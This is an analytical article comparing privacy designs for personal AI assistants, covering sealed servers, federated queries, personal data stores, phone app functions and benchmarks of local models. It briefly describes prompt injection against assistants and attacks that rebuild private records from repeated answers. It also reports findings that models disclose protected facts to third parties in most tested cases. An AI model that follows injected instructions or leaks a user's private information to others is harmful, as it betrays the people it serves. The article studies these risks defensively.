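Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with current DDR5 memory. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recovered secret keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass for a sealed one. The researchers also showed that the attack undermines the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips. Earlier that autumn, De Meulemeester and colleagues broke Intel's and AMD's protections on servers with older DDR4 memory, using a device that cost about $50.

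Both attacks require physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD say that their products aren't designed to withstand this. Sealed hardware is meant to protect data from the operator, who can enter the data centre at any time, although very few other people can get into Google's or Apple's. Opal's security proof doesn't cover these attacks, because it assumes that nobody has broken into the trusted execution environment.

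Apple has the best answer to this objection. It keeps a permanent record of every one of its servers at Google, and it requires two independent manufacturers to vouch for the software on components that could leak data, so a key stolen from one Intel processor should not be enough to break the protection. The system is also meant to prevent an attacker from steering a user towards a compromised machine, so Google would have trouble finding a particular person's request. These measures make an attack on one chosen person much harder, but they would offer less protection against an operator willing to tamper with many machines.

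### Trusting the manufacturer and its updates

Attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in whoever made the hardware and approved the software. When a Siri request runs on Apple's own servers, Apple makes the phone, the server and its chips, and writes the software on both ends. Using Google's data centre instead improves on this by splitting control between two companies, since Google runs the building and Apple still controls the software. Google seems to need outside hardware too. The first of its AI chips to support confidential computing, reported in November, relies on AMD processors although Google makes its own, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips, to secure*.

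Google's technical document also describes frequent software updates for security and reliability, and an audit covers only the versions the auditor saw. If a company, by choice or under a court order, approved a version that secretly kept copies of users' data, its devices would accept that version.

Public records make it risky for the company to alter the software. It would have to publish evidence of the change, which researchers could find, and because it can't easily single out one user, it would have to expose many people to the altered software. But researchers might not find the problem until after people had sent their data.

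### What attestation doesn't cover

A sealed server protects the data from the operator, but it doesn't protect the user from an assistant hijacked by prompt injection. The attack works as well on a model in a trusted execution environment as on any other, and the attestation stays valid throughout because the approved software is still running. Sullivan cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": an assistant is vulnerable if it can read private data, take in untrusted text and send information out, all of which the new Siri does.

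Approved software can also have ordinary bugs, and some information stays visible however good the encryption is. Opal's operator can see which user is connected, when, and whether the user is asking a question or storing something. Web searches also expose data, because a search engine has to read a query to answer it. If Siri looks up a restaurant from a private email, the restaurant's name leaves the sealed server.

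### Computing on encrypted data

*Homomorphic encryption* would remove the need to trust the hardware. It lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result, which only the user's device can decrypt. The server never has the key, so breaking into its chips would reveal nothing about the request.

The drawback is speed. THOR, a 2025 system by Moon and colleagues, took 10 minutes on one graphics chip to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model with about 110 million parameters. At that rate, a 500-word email would take most of an hour. Opal answers a question in about two seconds with a model nearly 200 times as large. Newer systems may be faster than THOR, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to run an assistant.

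### Who can read what

The table assumes that the sealed servers work as intended and that the device supplies the records, as it does with Siri.

| Who can read it? | Question | Raw records | Intermediate results | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | No, apart from web searches | Their own, as before | Any web searches | No |
| Assistant provider | No, unless it can read synced conversations | No | No, but with a memory in the cloud, the pattern of reads unless the design hides it | No, unless it can read synced conversations |
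| Other software on the device | If it can read the assistant's window or files | If it can read the index or the apps' files | If it can read the assistant's files | If it can read the assistant's window or files |
| Outside attackers | Through the device or a broken server | Through prompt injection, the device, a service or a broken server | Through prompt injection or a broken server | Through the device or a broken server |
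| Courts and governments | From the device, and possibly from synced conversations | From the device or a service | From the device, if it keeps them | From the device, and possibly from synced conversations |

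## Federated access: each source answers and keeps its records

In every design so far, a program outside the services reads the user's records, whether it runs on a laptop, on the assistant provider's servers or in sealed hardware. At the end of their ReQAP paper, Christmann and Weikum suggest an alternative in which ReQAP would ideally reach the data only through APIs and answer questions over "a federation of autonomous and encapsulated services". They considered this important for future research but unrealistic on the phones of 2025. They describe it in two sentences, so most of the design is still open.

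It doesn't specify, for example, what the APIs should return. An ordinary connector also uses an API, but that API returns the emails themselves, which somebody else's model then reads. In federated access in the strict sense, the mail service reads the mail on its own machines and returns only a result, such as "Italian dinner, 14 March, 20:00". The data is always current, and nobody makes another full copy of it.

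### Other things called federated

In *federated learning*, many devices train a shared model and send changes to the model instead of their records. This may produce a better model, but a user can't use it to find out how often they ate Italian food.

*Federated analytics* answers questions about groups of people. *LAFA* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets an analyst ask in plain language how the salaries of a university's professors compare with those of its PhD students. Each person's device holds one record, with the same columns as everybody else's. The devices encrypt their values, a server adds them up, and random noise hides any one person's contribution. The football question involves many sources with different columns, all about one person, so noise strong enough to hide that person's contribution would hide the whole answer.

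*FedV-KGQA* (Bappy and Seneviratne, 2026) comes closer. In its example, a film studio knows who directed each film and a streaming platform knows who acted in it, so neither alone can list the actors in Christopher Nolan's films. Each organisation keeps its facts and sends a server only embeddings of the films and people, from which the server picks the most likely answer. This works only if all the organisations use the same identifiers, and a workout tracker and a mailbox have no common identifier for last Sunday. The system also ranks candidate answers but doesn't count them. The paper makes no formal privacy claim, because the server might infer facts from the embeddings.

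### The football question with 40 matches

Suppose the workout service has a record of 40 matches, the mailbox contains evidence of 30 Italian dinners, and six of those dinners followed a match on the same day. A program called a *coordinator* splits the question into parts, sends them to the services and combines the results. It can do so in several ways:

| Method | What the mail service learns | What the coordinator learns |
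|---|---|---|
| Send the 40 match dates to the mail service | The 40 dates | The 40 dates and the six dinners |
| Fetch all the mail | That somebody fetched it | Everything in the mailbox |
| Get dates from both services and compare them | That the user asked about Italian dinners | 40 match dates and 30 dinner dates |

If most of the 40 match dates are Sundays in the football season, a mail service that receives them can probably guess what the user was doing. Fetching all the mail removes the need to send the dates but recreates the copy that federated access was meant to avoid.

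An attacker could make a query send one source's data to another. *A Prospective Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities within Link Traversal-Based Query Processing* (2022) describes a user, Alice, whose software collects details about her contacts from their data stores. One contact, Carol, adds a link to a fake query service. Alice's software may then send that service private data from another store, such as Bob's telephone number, as input for the next step. The paper suggests borrowing a rule from web browsers so that results from one site can't be used in a query to another, but warns that this could also prevent useful queries.

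Comparing dates from both services avoids copying the mailbox and reveals less to the mail service than sending it the match dates would. If the coordinator runs on the user's device, the 70 dates stay there. But to answer the question, the coordinator also needs times, because dates alone don't show whether a meal came before or after the match.

Duplicates are harder to remove without the full records. Suppose the calendar lists 35 football matches and the workout service recorded 40. If both return only totals, the coordinator can't tell how many matches appear in both, so the real number could be anywhere from 40 to 75. With dates, the coordinator can merge matches on the same day, but it will count two matches in a one-day tournament as one. A match described in a post the next morning will also get the wrong date unless the social network converts "yesterday" to the correct date. More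 detailed results would prevent some of these mistakes. The added privacy risk is small when the coordinator is local, but much larger when it is a cloud model.

### Matching dates without revealing them

The services can use cryptography to compare their lists without showing them to each other. Google (2019) released Private Join and Compute, a tool that lets two parties encrypt their lists and compute statistics about the items they have in common. According to its documentation, neither party learns which items those are. With 40 match dates in one list and 30 dinner dates in the other, the result would be the number of dates they share, 6.

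This would work if "after" meant only "on the same date". It can't check that the dinner came later, and the two companies would have to run the protocol together whenever one of their users asked such a question. A dishonest party could also submit a list with a single date, and the total would then reveal whether the other list contains that date.

*Multiparty computation* can handle more complicated questions. In one version, the data owners split every value into random-looking shares and distribute these among servers run by separate organisations, which compute the answer together without any of them seeing the data. *SMCQL* (Bater, Goel and colleagues, 2016) applied multiparty computation to a federation of private databases. A broker plans each query, and no database reveals its rows to the others, the broker or the person asking.

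These systems also have to hide how many records match at each step. *Shrinkwrap* (2018) explains that the size of an intermediate result and the time needed to compute it reveal something about the data. The usual remedy is to pad every result to its largest possible size, which for a join is every possible pair of records. The test personas in Christmann and Weikum's benchmark have on average 822 workouts and 636 emails, so a padded join of the two would contain about 523,000 pairs. Joining these to 2,106 calendar entries in the same way would produce 1.1 billion combinations.

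*ORQ* (Baum, Buxbaum and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth for most queries by counting or adding up records during the join. The football question seems to be an exception, because it joins records by date, compares the end of a match with the start of a meal, and allows several matches on one date. For such queries, ORQ compares every pair, which might still be manageable with half a million pairs. But everyone involved has to agree on the query in advance, so the servers know what the user is asking, and the data must already have a column for the cuisine.

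Encrypted search can also be slow. In a small test on crime reports, *Encrypted Federated Search Using Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) found that searching three databases took about 20.5 seconds with encryption and 0.174 seconds without it. One of the databases had only about 100 records.

### Who reads the email about the pizza oven?

None of these methods can infer "Italian" from an email that mentions only a pizza oven. The mail service needs its own language model to make that inference. Otherwise, it has to return the text to another party that can.

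A small model can make this inference. ReQAP uses one with at most 139 million parameters, which a mail company could easily run. The developer of a small workout or calendar app might find it harder to add a model and keep it up to date.

Separate models may also apply different definitions. The mail service might count any pizza as Italian while the calendar app counts only dinners at Italian restaurants, and the coordinator would add the two counts without detecting the mismatch. Sending a definition with the question, such as "count pizza and pasta, including at home", could reduce the problem, but it would reveal more to each service about what the user wants to know.

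Returning only results also makes mistakes harder to find. Christmann and Weikum consider it vital for trust that users can trace an answer back to its sources. The student whose "most expensive purchase" turned out to be an advertisement for an apartment could see the mistake because ReQAP displayed the message. If a mail service had returned only "€730", the student could not have seen it. The service could instead return the figure with a link that opens the message in the user's own mail app, so that the user can check the figure without showing the message to the coordinator.

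A strict format for results helps limit the harm from prompt injection. The mail service's model could still follow a hidden instruction in an email, but if it may return only dates and times, it has little room to pass on a password-reset link.

### Sending code to a personal data store

Several projects return answers instead of records, but first move the records into a *personal data store*, which the user controls. More than a decade ago, de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues (2014), in *openPDS*, developed such a store with a mechanism called SafeAnswers. A music app that wants to choose a song to suit the user's activity would use it as follows:

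1. The app asks to install a small program, called a module, in the user's store.
2. The user sees which data the module will read and examples of the answers it will send back, and decides whether to allow it.
3. When the app needs a song, the module reads the permitted data inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the program can do.
4. The store checks the result and sends the app only the name of the song.

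The company behind the app receives no location or movement data. A module for the football question could return "6" in the same way. De Montjoye and colleagues tried openPDS in a study that used phones to monitor people with conditions such as depression, along with healthy controls, for a month. On average, participants rated their comfort with the data collection at 4 out of 5. A second study enrolled 70 young parents in and around Trento, Italy.

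SafeAnswers limits what leaves the store, but openPDS still keeps the user's data in one place. This makes joins easy, but anyone who breaks in gets everything, as with an export.

The Solid project stores a user's data in a pod, and the user decides which apps and people may read which parts of it. *SocialGenPod* (Vizgirda, Zhao and Goel, 2024) connected pods to language models. In its example, Alice kept project notes in her pod, and her colleague Bob asked an assistant about them. Solid servers couldn't search documents by meaning, so a separate retrieval service copied Alice's documents, searched them and passed the relevant ones to the model. Bob saw only the answers. The paper suggests that pod hosts could run the retrieval service, since users already trust them with the data.

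A newer proposal came out of the Global Memory Workshop in March 2026, which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) organised with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla Foundation and Amazon Web Services. HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) describes a store of personal context that the user can take from one assistant to another. A component called a router checks each request against the user's permissions, picks the few relevant items and removes unrelated details. For example, a child's new clinic could get the vaccination record without the rest of the medical file. A log records which assistant read what.

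The router has to understand the data to choose what to release. According to Stanford HAI, most existing memory systems do this filtering with models behind an API, so they send private data to an outside company before filtering it. The report recommends running the router on the user's device or somewhere else the user controls.

### Apps on the same phone

A phone already has a mail app, a calendar and perhaps a workout tracker, each with its own data. If an assistant could query these apps, users wouldn't have to move their records into a pod.

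Android does this through *AppFunctions*. A developer declares a function, such as "create a note" or "search emails", and describes what it does. Android keeps a list of these functions, and an assistant picks one, fills in the details and runs it. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* compares the apps to MCP servers that run on the phone. For example, a user can ask Gemini for pictures of their cat from Samsung Gallery (InfoQ, 2026). Thurrott's *Google Outlines How AI Agents Will Interact with Android Apps* reports that Google put the first of these functions into Gemini for the Samsung Galaxy S26 phones but still described the technology as early-stage.

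By late November 2026, AppFunctions worked on phones with Android 16 or later, but developers who wanted Gemini to use their apps had to join a preview programme. Until an app's functions were published, only registered testers could use them with Gemini. Android lets only authorised system assistants call functions in other companies' apps, so an independent program such as ReQAP cannot call them.

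Google's example of a mail function takes a search term and returns a list of email summaries. This is closer to a connector than to federated access. The function runs on the phone, but if the assistant uses a cloud model, the summaries will probably go to the model's provider. AppFunctions could support a stricter design, because the developer decides what a function returns. For example, a mail app could offer a function that returns only the times of meals of a given cuisine.

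Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (June 2026) describes two ways for developers to make their apps' content available to Siri through Apple's App Intents system. Apple prefers that developers add the content to the phone's own index, which Siri can search by meaning. This is materialisation on a small scale, since the phone gets a second searchable copy. If the content is too large or changes too often to index, or is stored on a server, Siri can instead pass the user's words to the app, which does its own search and returns the matching items.

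The alternative is closer to Christmann and Weikum's proposal. Siri does not search by meaning here, but the app controls the search, so a mail app could use its own model to find the pizza oven. Crosley writes in *App Intents in iOS 27* that an app can now ask to keep working on a request past the old 30-second background limit, which might give it time to read a year's mail. The app would still return messages, not a count.

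Siri can carry out requests that fit categories Apple has defined, such as mail, photos and messages. A function that lists meals by cuisine might not fit any of them. In zulfishah's forum thread *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a developer asked whether Siri would also work with such functions and called the documentation ambiguous.

Christmann and Weikum's conclusion is therefore partly out of date. Assistants on both major phone systems can now send a request to another company's app and get a structured result. That is nearly federated access for "When is my next meeting?", because the one record the app returns is also the answer. Answering the football question this way remains unrealistic. The mail, calendar, workout and social apps would each need a suitable function and have to report times in a compatible form, and the user would have to rely on Google's or Apple's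 assistant to combine the results.

### Why services would take part

A service has little to gain from helping another company's assistant. Stanford HAI points out that the platforms best placed to build a detailed picture of a user also benefit most from keeping it to themselves. The service would also have to pay to run a language model over the user's mail for a competitor.

But companies do cooperate on private computations when they have a commercial reason to. Ion, Kreuter and colleagues at Google describe how companies use private joins to measure how often advertising leads to sales. App developers may similarly want Gemini or Siri to use their apps, because they fear losing users to apps that work with the assistant. A company that refuses to give a competitor its users' records might also be less reluctant to return six dates. Where companies have no commercial reason to cooperate,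 the law may have to require it.

### Rebuilding records from small answers

Answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a record. Suppose a user had one appointment at an oncology clinic last year, and the calendar app answers only yes or no. Asking whether the appointment was before July roughly halves the possible dates. After nine such questions, the assistant knows the exact day, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 512 possibilities. Vizgirda and colleagues warn that someone could similarly recover whole documents from a pod by repeatedly prompting its assistant.

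Someone can also combine answers from different sources. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives the example of a customer called John. One source links his name to a customer number, another lists purchases of a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and a third has no heart diagnosis for him. Together, the answers suggest John is worried about an undiagnosed heart condition.

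Patil and colleagues tested defences against this in 119 invented scenarios, some harmful and some harmless. Each source was a language model with its own data table, and another model questioned them using a correct plan that the researchers supplied. The results table gives the ranges across the models tested.

| How the sources decide whether to answer | Harmful questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
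|---|---|---|
| Each reasons about the question step by step | 31–39% for two of the three models | 64–76% |
| Each also tries to infer what the questioner is after | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| All share their histories, and any one can block the answer | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Sharing histories gave the best balance, but it would be a strange choice for a personal assistant because each service would see the questions sent to the others and their replies. The mail service, for example, would receive information about the football matches.

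De Montjoye and colleagues consider other defences. A store can refuse questions that overlap too much with earlier ones, although a refusal may reveal information. It can add noise to its answers, but a count of six is not much use if the true count might be four or eight. It can also look for suspicious behaviour, such as an app that used to ask for the user's location three times a day and now asks every minute.

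The danger depends on where the coordinator runs. A program on the user's device could reconstruct their records without harm, since users are entitled to all of them. If the coordinator is a cloud model, its provider can collect the answers over months. Federated access therefore works best with a local coordinator, which needs to plan and compare dates but never has to read the mail.

### Waiting for the slowest source

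An answer that needs four services has to wait for the slowest of them. If each one replies within two seconds 95% of the time, all four will do so only 81% of the time.

Querying too many sources makes this worse. *Agentic SPARQL* (2026), which studies language models that query several online databases, notes that few catalogues describe what each source contains, so software often queries irrelevant sources. *Towards Querying in Decentralized Environments with Privacy-Preserving Aggregation* (2020) proposes that each Solid pod publish an encrypted summary of its contents. Software could then skip irrelevant pods without first reading any pod's contents.

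De Montjoye and colleagues suggest computing some answers in advance and storing them. This suits the football question, because last year's match dates won't change. The device could keep those 40 dates and ask the workout service only about new matches. This means copying a little of the data to the device, but 40 dates reveal far less than the full workout history with its heart rates and routes.

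### Why few people use pods

Personal data stores have been available for years without becoming popular. The review *Personal Data Stores (PDS)* compares 11 platforms, including openPDS, Solid, Mydex and Digi.me. In 2014, De Montjoye and colleagues described the difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem, with users waiting for compatible services and services waiting for users. Stanford HAI says that Solid-style pods are also awkward for people to host themselves, have few mature apps, and offer little support for setting permissions in ordinary language.

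Stanford HAI expects language models to help pods, because people can tell an assistant what to remember or share instead of filing data and adjusting settings. Assistants that work across many apps also give users a better reason to have a pod. Both could make pods more successful than before, but neither obliges a mail company to put data in one. Functions in phone apps have a better chance of spreading, since the apps and their data are already on the phone and users don't have to set anything up.

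### Who can read what

The table applies to a local coordinator that gets only dates and times from each service and doesn't pass one service's results to another. If the coordinator is a cloud model, the assistant provider can read the question, the dates and times, and the answer.

| Who can read it? | Question | Raw records | Intermediate results | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | The part sent to each one | Their own, as before | Only the results each one produces | No |
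| Assistant provider | No | No | No | No |
| Other software on the device | If it can read the assistant's window or files | If it can read the apps' files | If it can read the assistant's files | If it can read the assistant's window or files |
| Outside attackers | Through the device, or in part through a service | Through a service or its app, or gradually through repeated questions | Through the device, or in part through a service | Through the device |
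| Courts and governments | From the device, or in part from a service that logs requests | From a service or the device | From the device, or in part from a service, if they keep them | From the device, if it keeps it |

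## Are local models good enough?

A user who exports everything to the device needs a local model for the whole job, while delegation needs one for the private part of each request. If local models could do everything a personal assistant does, few reasons would remain to send personal data to a cloud model. Current local models are fairly good at finding records and answering simple questions from them, but poor at acting across many apps.

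Whether a local model is good enough depends largely on the device, because memory limits the size of the model it can run. Software often compresses a model so that each parameter takes up half a byte. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, and one with 32 billion needs about 16, plus room for the text it is processing. The smaller model fits on an ordinary laptop and perhaps on an expensive phone, while the larger one needs a well-equipped computer.

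### Finding the records

Zerhoudi and colleagues, who proposed sending only embeddings to remote indexes, mainly studied how well a laptop can search its own files. They used an Apple laptop with an M1 chip and 16 gigabytes of memory, and an embedding model with only 22 million parameters. They searched collections of 1,000 to 1 million short web passages, with 200 test queries per collection.

The scores below are nDCG@10, which is higher when a system puts relevant passages nearer the top of its first ten results. A perfect ranking scores 1.

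| Documents | Search by embedding | Keyword search | Time to prepare the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.835 | 2.4 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.969 | 0.711 | 22.6 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.910 | 0.592 | 3.2 minutes |
| 500,000 | 0.789 | 0.448 | 31.6 minutes |
| 1 million | 0.736 | 0.409 | 47.5 minutes |

Once the embeddings were ready, a typical search took between 9 and 41 milliseconds. A cheaper laptop without a separate graphics chip ranked the documents equally well but took 18 minutes to prepare 100,000 of them.

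Many people's data would fit within the range where the search works well. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a finding that office workers typically keep 30,000 to 190,000 files, and each persona in Christmann and Weikum's benchmark has about 40,000 events. But Opal's simulated year of one person's life contained 184,000 records, so a decade of mail and messages could exceed a million.

The laptop scored 0.910 on the collection of 100,000 documents. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe this as more than 91% of "remote-equivalent" quality, which overstates what they measured, because they ran no remote search engine on the same collections. The score falls as the collection grows because more passages resemble the right one. A data centre running the same embedding model would have the same problem. It could run a larger model, but the experiment doesn't show how much that would help.

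The subject of the documents also made a large difference. The laptop scored 0.888 with 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and 0.545 with 10,000 passages about finance. None of the collections contained personal mail or calendars, so scores for personal records could be higher or lower than those in the table.

A good ranking is also not enough for the football question. The measure covers only the first ten results, but Christmann's example has 67 football records, so a search could rank ten of them perfectly and miss the other 57. This is why ReQAP needs its extra classifiers.

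### Answering from the records

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested how well several models answered 300 factual questions when given the five best passages for each. For the 147 questions with a short reference answer, such as a name or a date, they counted how often a model's reply contained that answer.

| Model | Parameters | Replies containing the reference answer | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
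| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 51.3% | 1.6 seconds |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 52.7% | 2.2 seconds |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 56.0% | 4.0 seconds |
| Gemma 4 E4B | about 4 billion | 10.0% | 10.5 seconds |
| GPT-4o-mini (cloud) | Not given | 60.0% | 0.9 seconds |

The best local model came within 4 percentage points of the cloud model, GPT-4o-mini. That is a difference of about six questions, which could be chance. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model when OpenAI released it in July 2024, and it was almost two years old when the paper appeared. The result therefore shows that a laptop can nearly match a small cloud model from 2024 at picking a fact out of a passage, but it is weak evidence of how local models compare with the best cloud models of 2026. Qwen2.5 also dates from 2024, so newer local models might do better.

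Stronger models also have little room to score higher on this task. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored less than 5 points above one about a fifth of its size. Gemma 4 E4B was an exception and did poorly. Zerhoudi and colleagues think it often hedged or refused to answer. But the even smaller Gemma 4 E2B did well on its own in P2Skill's tests, so the cause may be how Zerhoudi and colleagues set up the model.

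*Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison with newer cloud models. Its benchmark, JARVIS-Bench, is built from the records of 42 people who logged their meals, work, shopping, exercise and other activities for 28 to 44 days. The participants also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and the models had to predict those answers from the logs. About half of the events in each log were real. A language model wrote the rest to fill in the gaps, partly by planting clues to the participants' preferences.

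| Model | No log | First 14 days | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (cloud) | 35.0% | 51.2% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.8% | 47.1% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 36.0% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35.2% | 43.5% | 32.8% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The two larger local models, with 31 and 27 billion parameters, came within 6 points of GPT-6 Astra and beat GPT-5, OpenAI's best model in August 2025, which scored 43.4%. But all the models scored about 35% without any log, so the gain from the log is a fairer comparison. The full log raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 20 points and the two local models' scores by 13 to 15.

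The 9-billion-parameter model, which is closer to what an ordinary laptop can run, did worse with the full log than with no log. Most of the full logs were between 60,000 and 100,000 tokens. With only the first two weeks of the log, the model gained 8 points. Small models may therefore need software that gives them a little text at a time, as ReQAP does when it reads events one by one.

Zhang and Ma (2026) found in *MEMARENA* that this kind of software can matter more than model size. They simulated 15 days of conversations among 50 people, each with a personal assistant that had access only to its owner's conversations. They tested models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on questions about those conversations. The table shows the share of reasoning questions the models answered correctly with each of two systems for storing and finding memories.

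| How the model gets the conversations | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Memobase, which stores a profile of extracted facts | 19.9% | 16.0% |
| MemSearch, which searches the original conversations | 41.1% | 45.5% |
| The researchers supply the right conversations | 58.6% | 70.0% |

Switching from Memobase to MemSearch added 21 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. Using a model four times as large added only 4 points with MemSearch, but 11 when Zhang and Ma supplied the right conversations. A user with a limited budget would therefore gain more from better search than from a larger model, at least until the search improves. Zhang and Ma tested no cloud models, so their results can't show how far local models lag behind them.

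### Acting across many apps

Local models do much worse when they have to carry out a task in several apps. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) gave models control of a simulated computer belonging to Michael Scott, a character from the television series *The Office*. The computer had copies of 17 web services, including a mailbox, a bank and an airline, with about 42,000 rows of data in total. The 184 tasks came from requests by real users of OpenClaw, a personal assistant program. In one task, Michael has booked trips to Jamaica and Barbados and wants to know whether he can afford both.

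Several of the same researchers also built a simulated iPhone. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) filled 26 apps with the data of an invented San Francisco professional and wrote 133 tasks. Some tasks needed one app and others needed up to eight. A further group required the model to work out a habit from the data, such as the user's usual running schedule, and act on it.

| Tasks completed | Claude Opus 4.6 (cloud) | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Qwen3.5 9B |
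|---|---|---|---|
| Computer: all tasks | 55.4% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Computer: tasks with seven or more apps | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| iPhone: one app | 81.5% | 48.1% | Not tested |
| iPhone: several apps | 36.7% | 0% | Not tested |
| iPhone: habits | 54.3% | 2.2% | Not tested |

Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, which makes it fast for its size. It still needs memory for all 35 billion, so it would fit on a well-equipped computer but not on a phone. Its score on the simulated computer rose to 42.5% of the available credit when partial successes counted, against 81.8% for Opus, so it often did part of a task that somebody would have had to finish. The 9-billion-parameter model completed no tasks that involved looking up a fact, adding up records, comparing sources or inferring a habit, and the football question requires several of these.

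In both benchmarks, the models worked from screenshots, which adds difficulties unrelated to understanding the user's life. Small changes to the controls had large effects. The 9-billion-parameter model earned 20.2% of the available credit with only a mouse and keyboard, but 7.0% when it could also type commands to the computer.

The iPhone results in the table come from a version of the test that also gave the models a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen. Apple makes this description available to outside developers only through a testing tool that requires a Mac, so an independent assistant on a real phone would not have it. Both models did badly when they had only the screen to look at, with Opus completing 8.7% of the habit tasks and Qwen 4.3%.

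With connectors and functions in phone apps, a model doesn't have to operate the screen, but local models still lag far behind cloud models. In PAAC's airline tests, which let the models use such tools, the cloud model completed nearly twice as many tasks as the local one. SPIEval, the benchmark of brief requests such as "Call my manager", also uses tools, but Ye and colleagues tested no models small enough for a phone. For the three best models they tested, 79% of the failures came from filling in a wrong detail, such as the wrong phone number. GPT-5.5's score rose from 28.5% to 57.3% when it reasoned at length before acting. Longer reasoning may help local models too, but it takes more time and battery power.

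An assistant that replies to other people must also withhold private information from them. Zhang and Ma tested this with questions such as a friend asking about somebody else's medical appointment. When given the relevant conversations, the models revealed the protected fact in 75–99% of the cases where they should have withheld it. Labelling each item as allowed or denied barely helped. Zhang and Ma didn't test cloud models, which might do no better. But running the model at home only keeps a diagnosis from the assistant provider. It doesn't stop the assistant from revealing it to other people.

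### How far behind local models are

The newest estimate for consumer hardware, from August 2025, is more than a year old. The research group Epoch AI found that a single NVIDIA RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks.

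Newer estimates cover *open-weight* models (ones anyone can download) of any size, and many of these are far too large for a home computer. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) added that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated on 3 December that two new models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo, were 93 and 177 days behind, respectively.

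The estimates come from different methods, so a change from four months to 93 days doesn't prove that the lag is shrinking. They suggest a minimum lag for consumer hardware, since open-weight models that fit on a laptop can't be ahead of the best open-weight model of any size. The gap in ability may also grow even if the lag in months stays the same, because the best models can improve more in four months than they used to.

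A local model is useful if it can handle what its user asks, even if the best cloud model is better, and everyday requests don't necessarily get harder as models improve. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often local models do at least as well as a leading cloud model on everyday chat and reasoning questions. The best local model did so 23.2% of the time in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025, according to the investor Tunguz in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center* (2026). The figure reached 89% in 2026 when software chose the most suitable local model for each question, although the user would have to keep several models on the device.

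These figures and the benchmark results are compatible. Local models have caught up on most of what people type into a chatbot, but they remain far behind on tasks that take dozens of steps. A mistake early in a long task can spoil everything after it. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and every step has to be right, it will complete a 50-step task 36% of the time. At 95% per step, the rate falls to 8%.

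### Memory, battery and speed

The models that did well on JARVIS-Bench need about 14 to 16 gigabytes of memory for their parameters alone. AI data centres have made memory chips scarce, which is raising the prices of phones and computers. The growth of cloud AI is therefore making local AI more expensive, and the people with the least money will probably have to wait longest for it.

Answering a single question locally uses little battery. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured 27 milliwatt-hours for each answer from the 7-billion-parameter model on their laptop, or about 0.2% of a phone's full charge. Sending the question to GPT-4o-mini used 0.6 milliwatt-hours on the laptop. They estimate that the cloud model used more energy in total, mostly in the data centre.

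On the simulated computer, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model took an average of 69 steps per task. If each step used as much energy and time as one of those answers, a task would use about an eighth of a phone's charge and take five minutes. Both figures would probably be higher in practice because the model also has to process a picture of the screen. The laptop drew 23 watts while answering, more than a phone could sustain without overheating, so a phone would have to run the model more slowly.

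Speed also limits the use of larger models. Zhang and Ma measured the delay before the first word of an answer on an NVIDIA Spark GB10, a computer for running AI locally that has 128 gigabytes of memory. With MemSearch, the 8-billion-parameter model took 1.2 seconds and the 32-billion-parameter model took 5.2 seconds. A user might accept a five-second delay for one answer, but the same delay before each of an assistant's 50 steps would add more than four minutes of waiting.

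A local model can do some work while nobody is waiting. A laptop plugged in overnight could go through the day's new mail and label each restaurant visit with a cuisine. This labelling would suit a local model well because it requires many easy decisions rather than one long chain of hard ones. The next morning, answering the football question would need only a search and a count.

### What local models can handle now

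A local model on an ordinary laptop can find a document, look up a fact in it, and draft or rewrite a letter. This covers questions about a single record, which Tan and colleagues found to be the most common kind. On a better computer, a local model can also draw conclusions about its user's habits from a few weeks of records nearly as well as a leading cloud model. It can do some simple tasks in a single app, but it succeeds only about half the time, so the user has to check the result.

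Local models still cannot plan a trip using the user's calendar, mailbox and bank account. Users who want an assistant to do this need a cloud model, and will sometimes have to correct it.

Counting questions lie in between. ReQAP got most of its answers wrong whether it used its small local planner or GPT-4o. It isn't clear whether a current cloud model would do much better in the same system, or whether most of the errors come from the search and the design of the operators.

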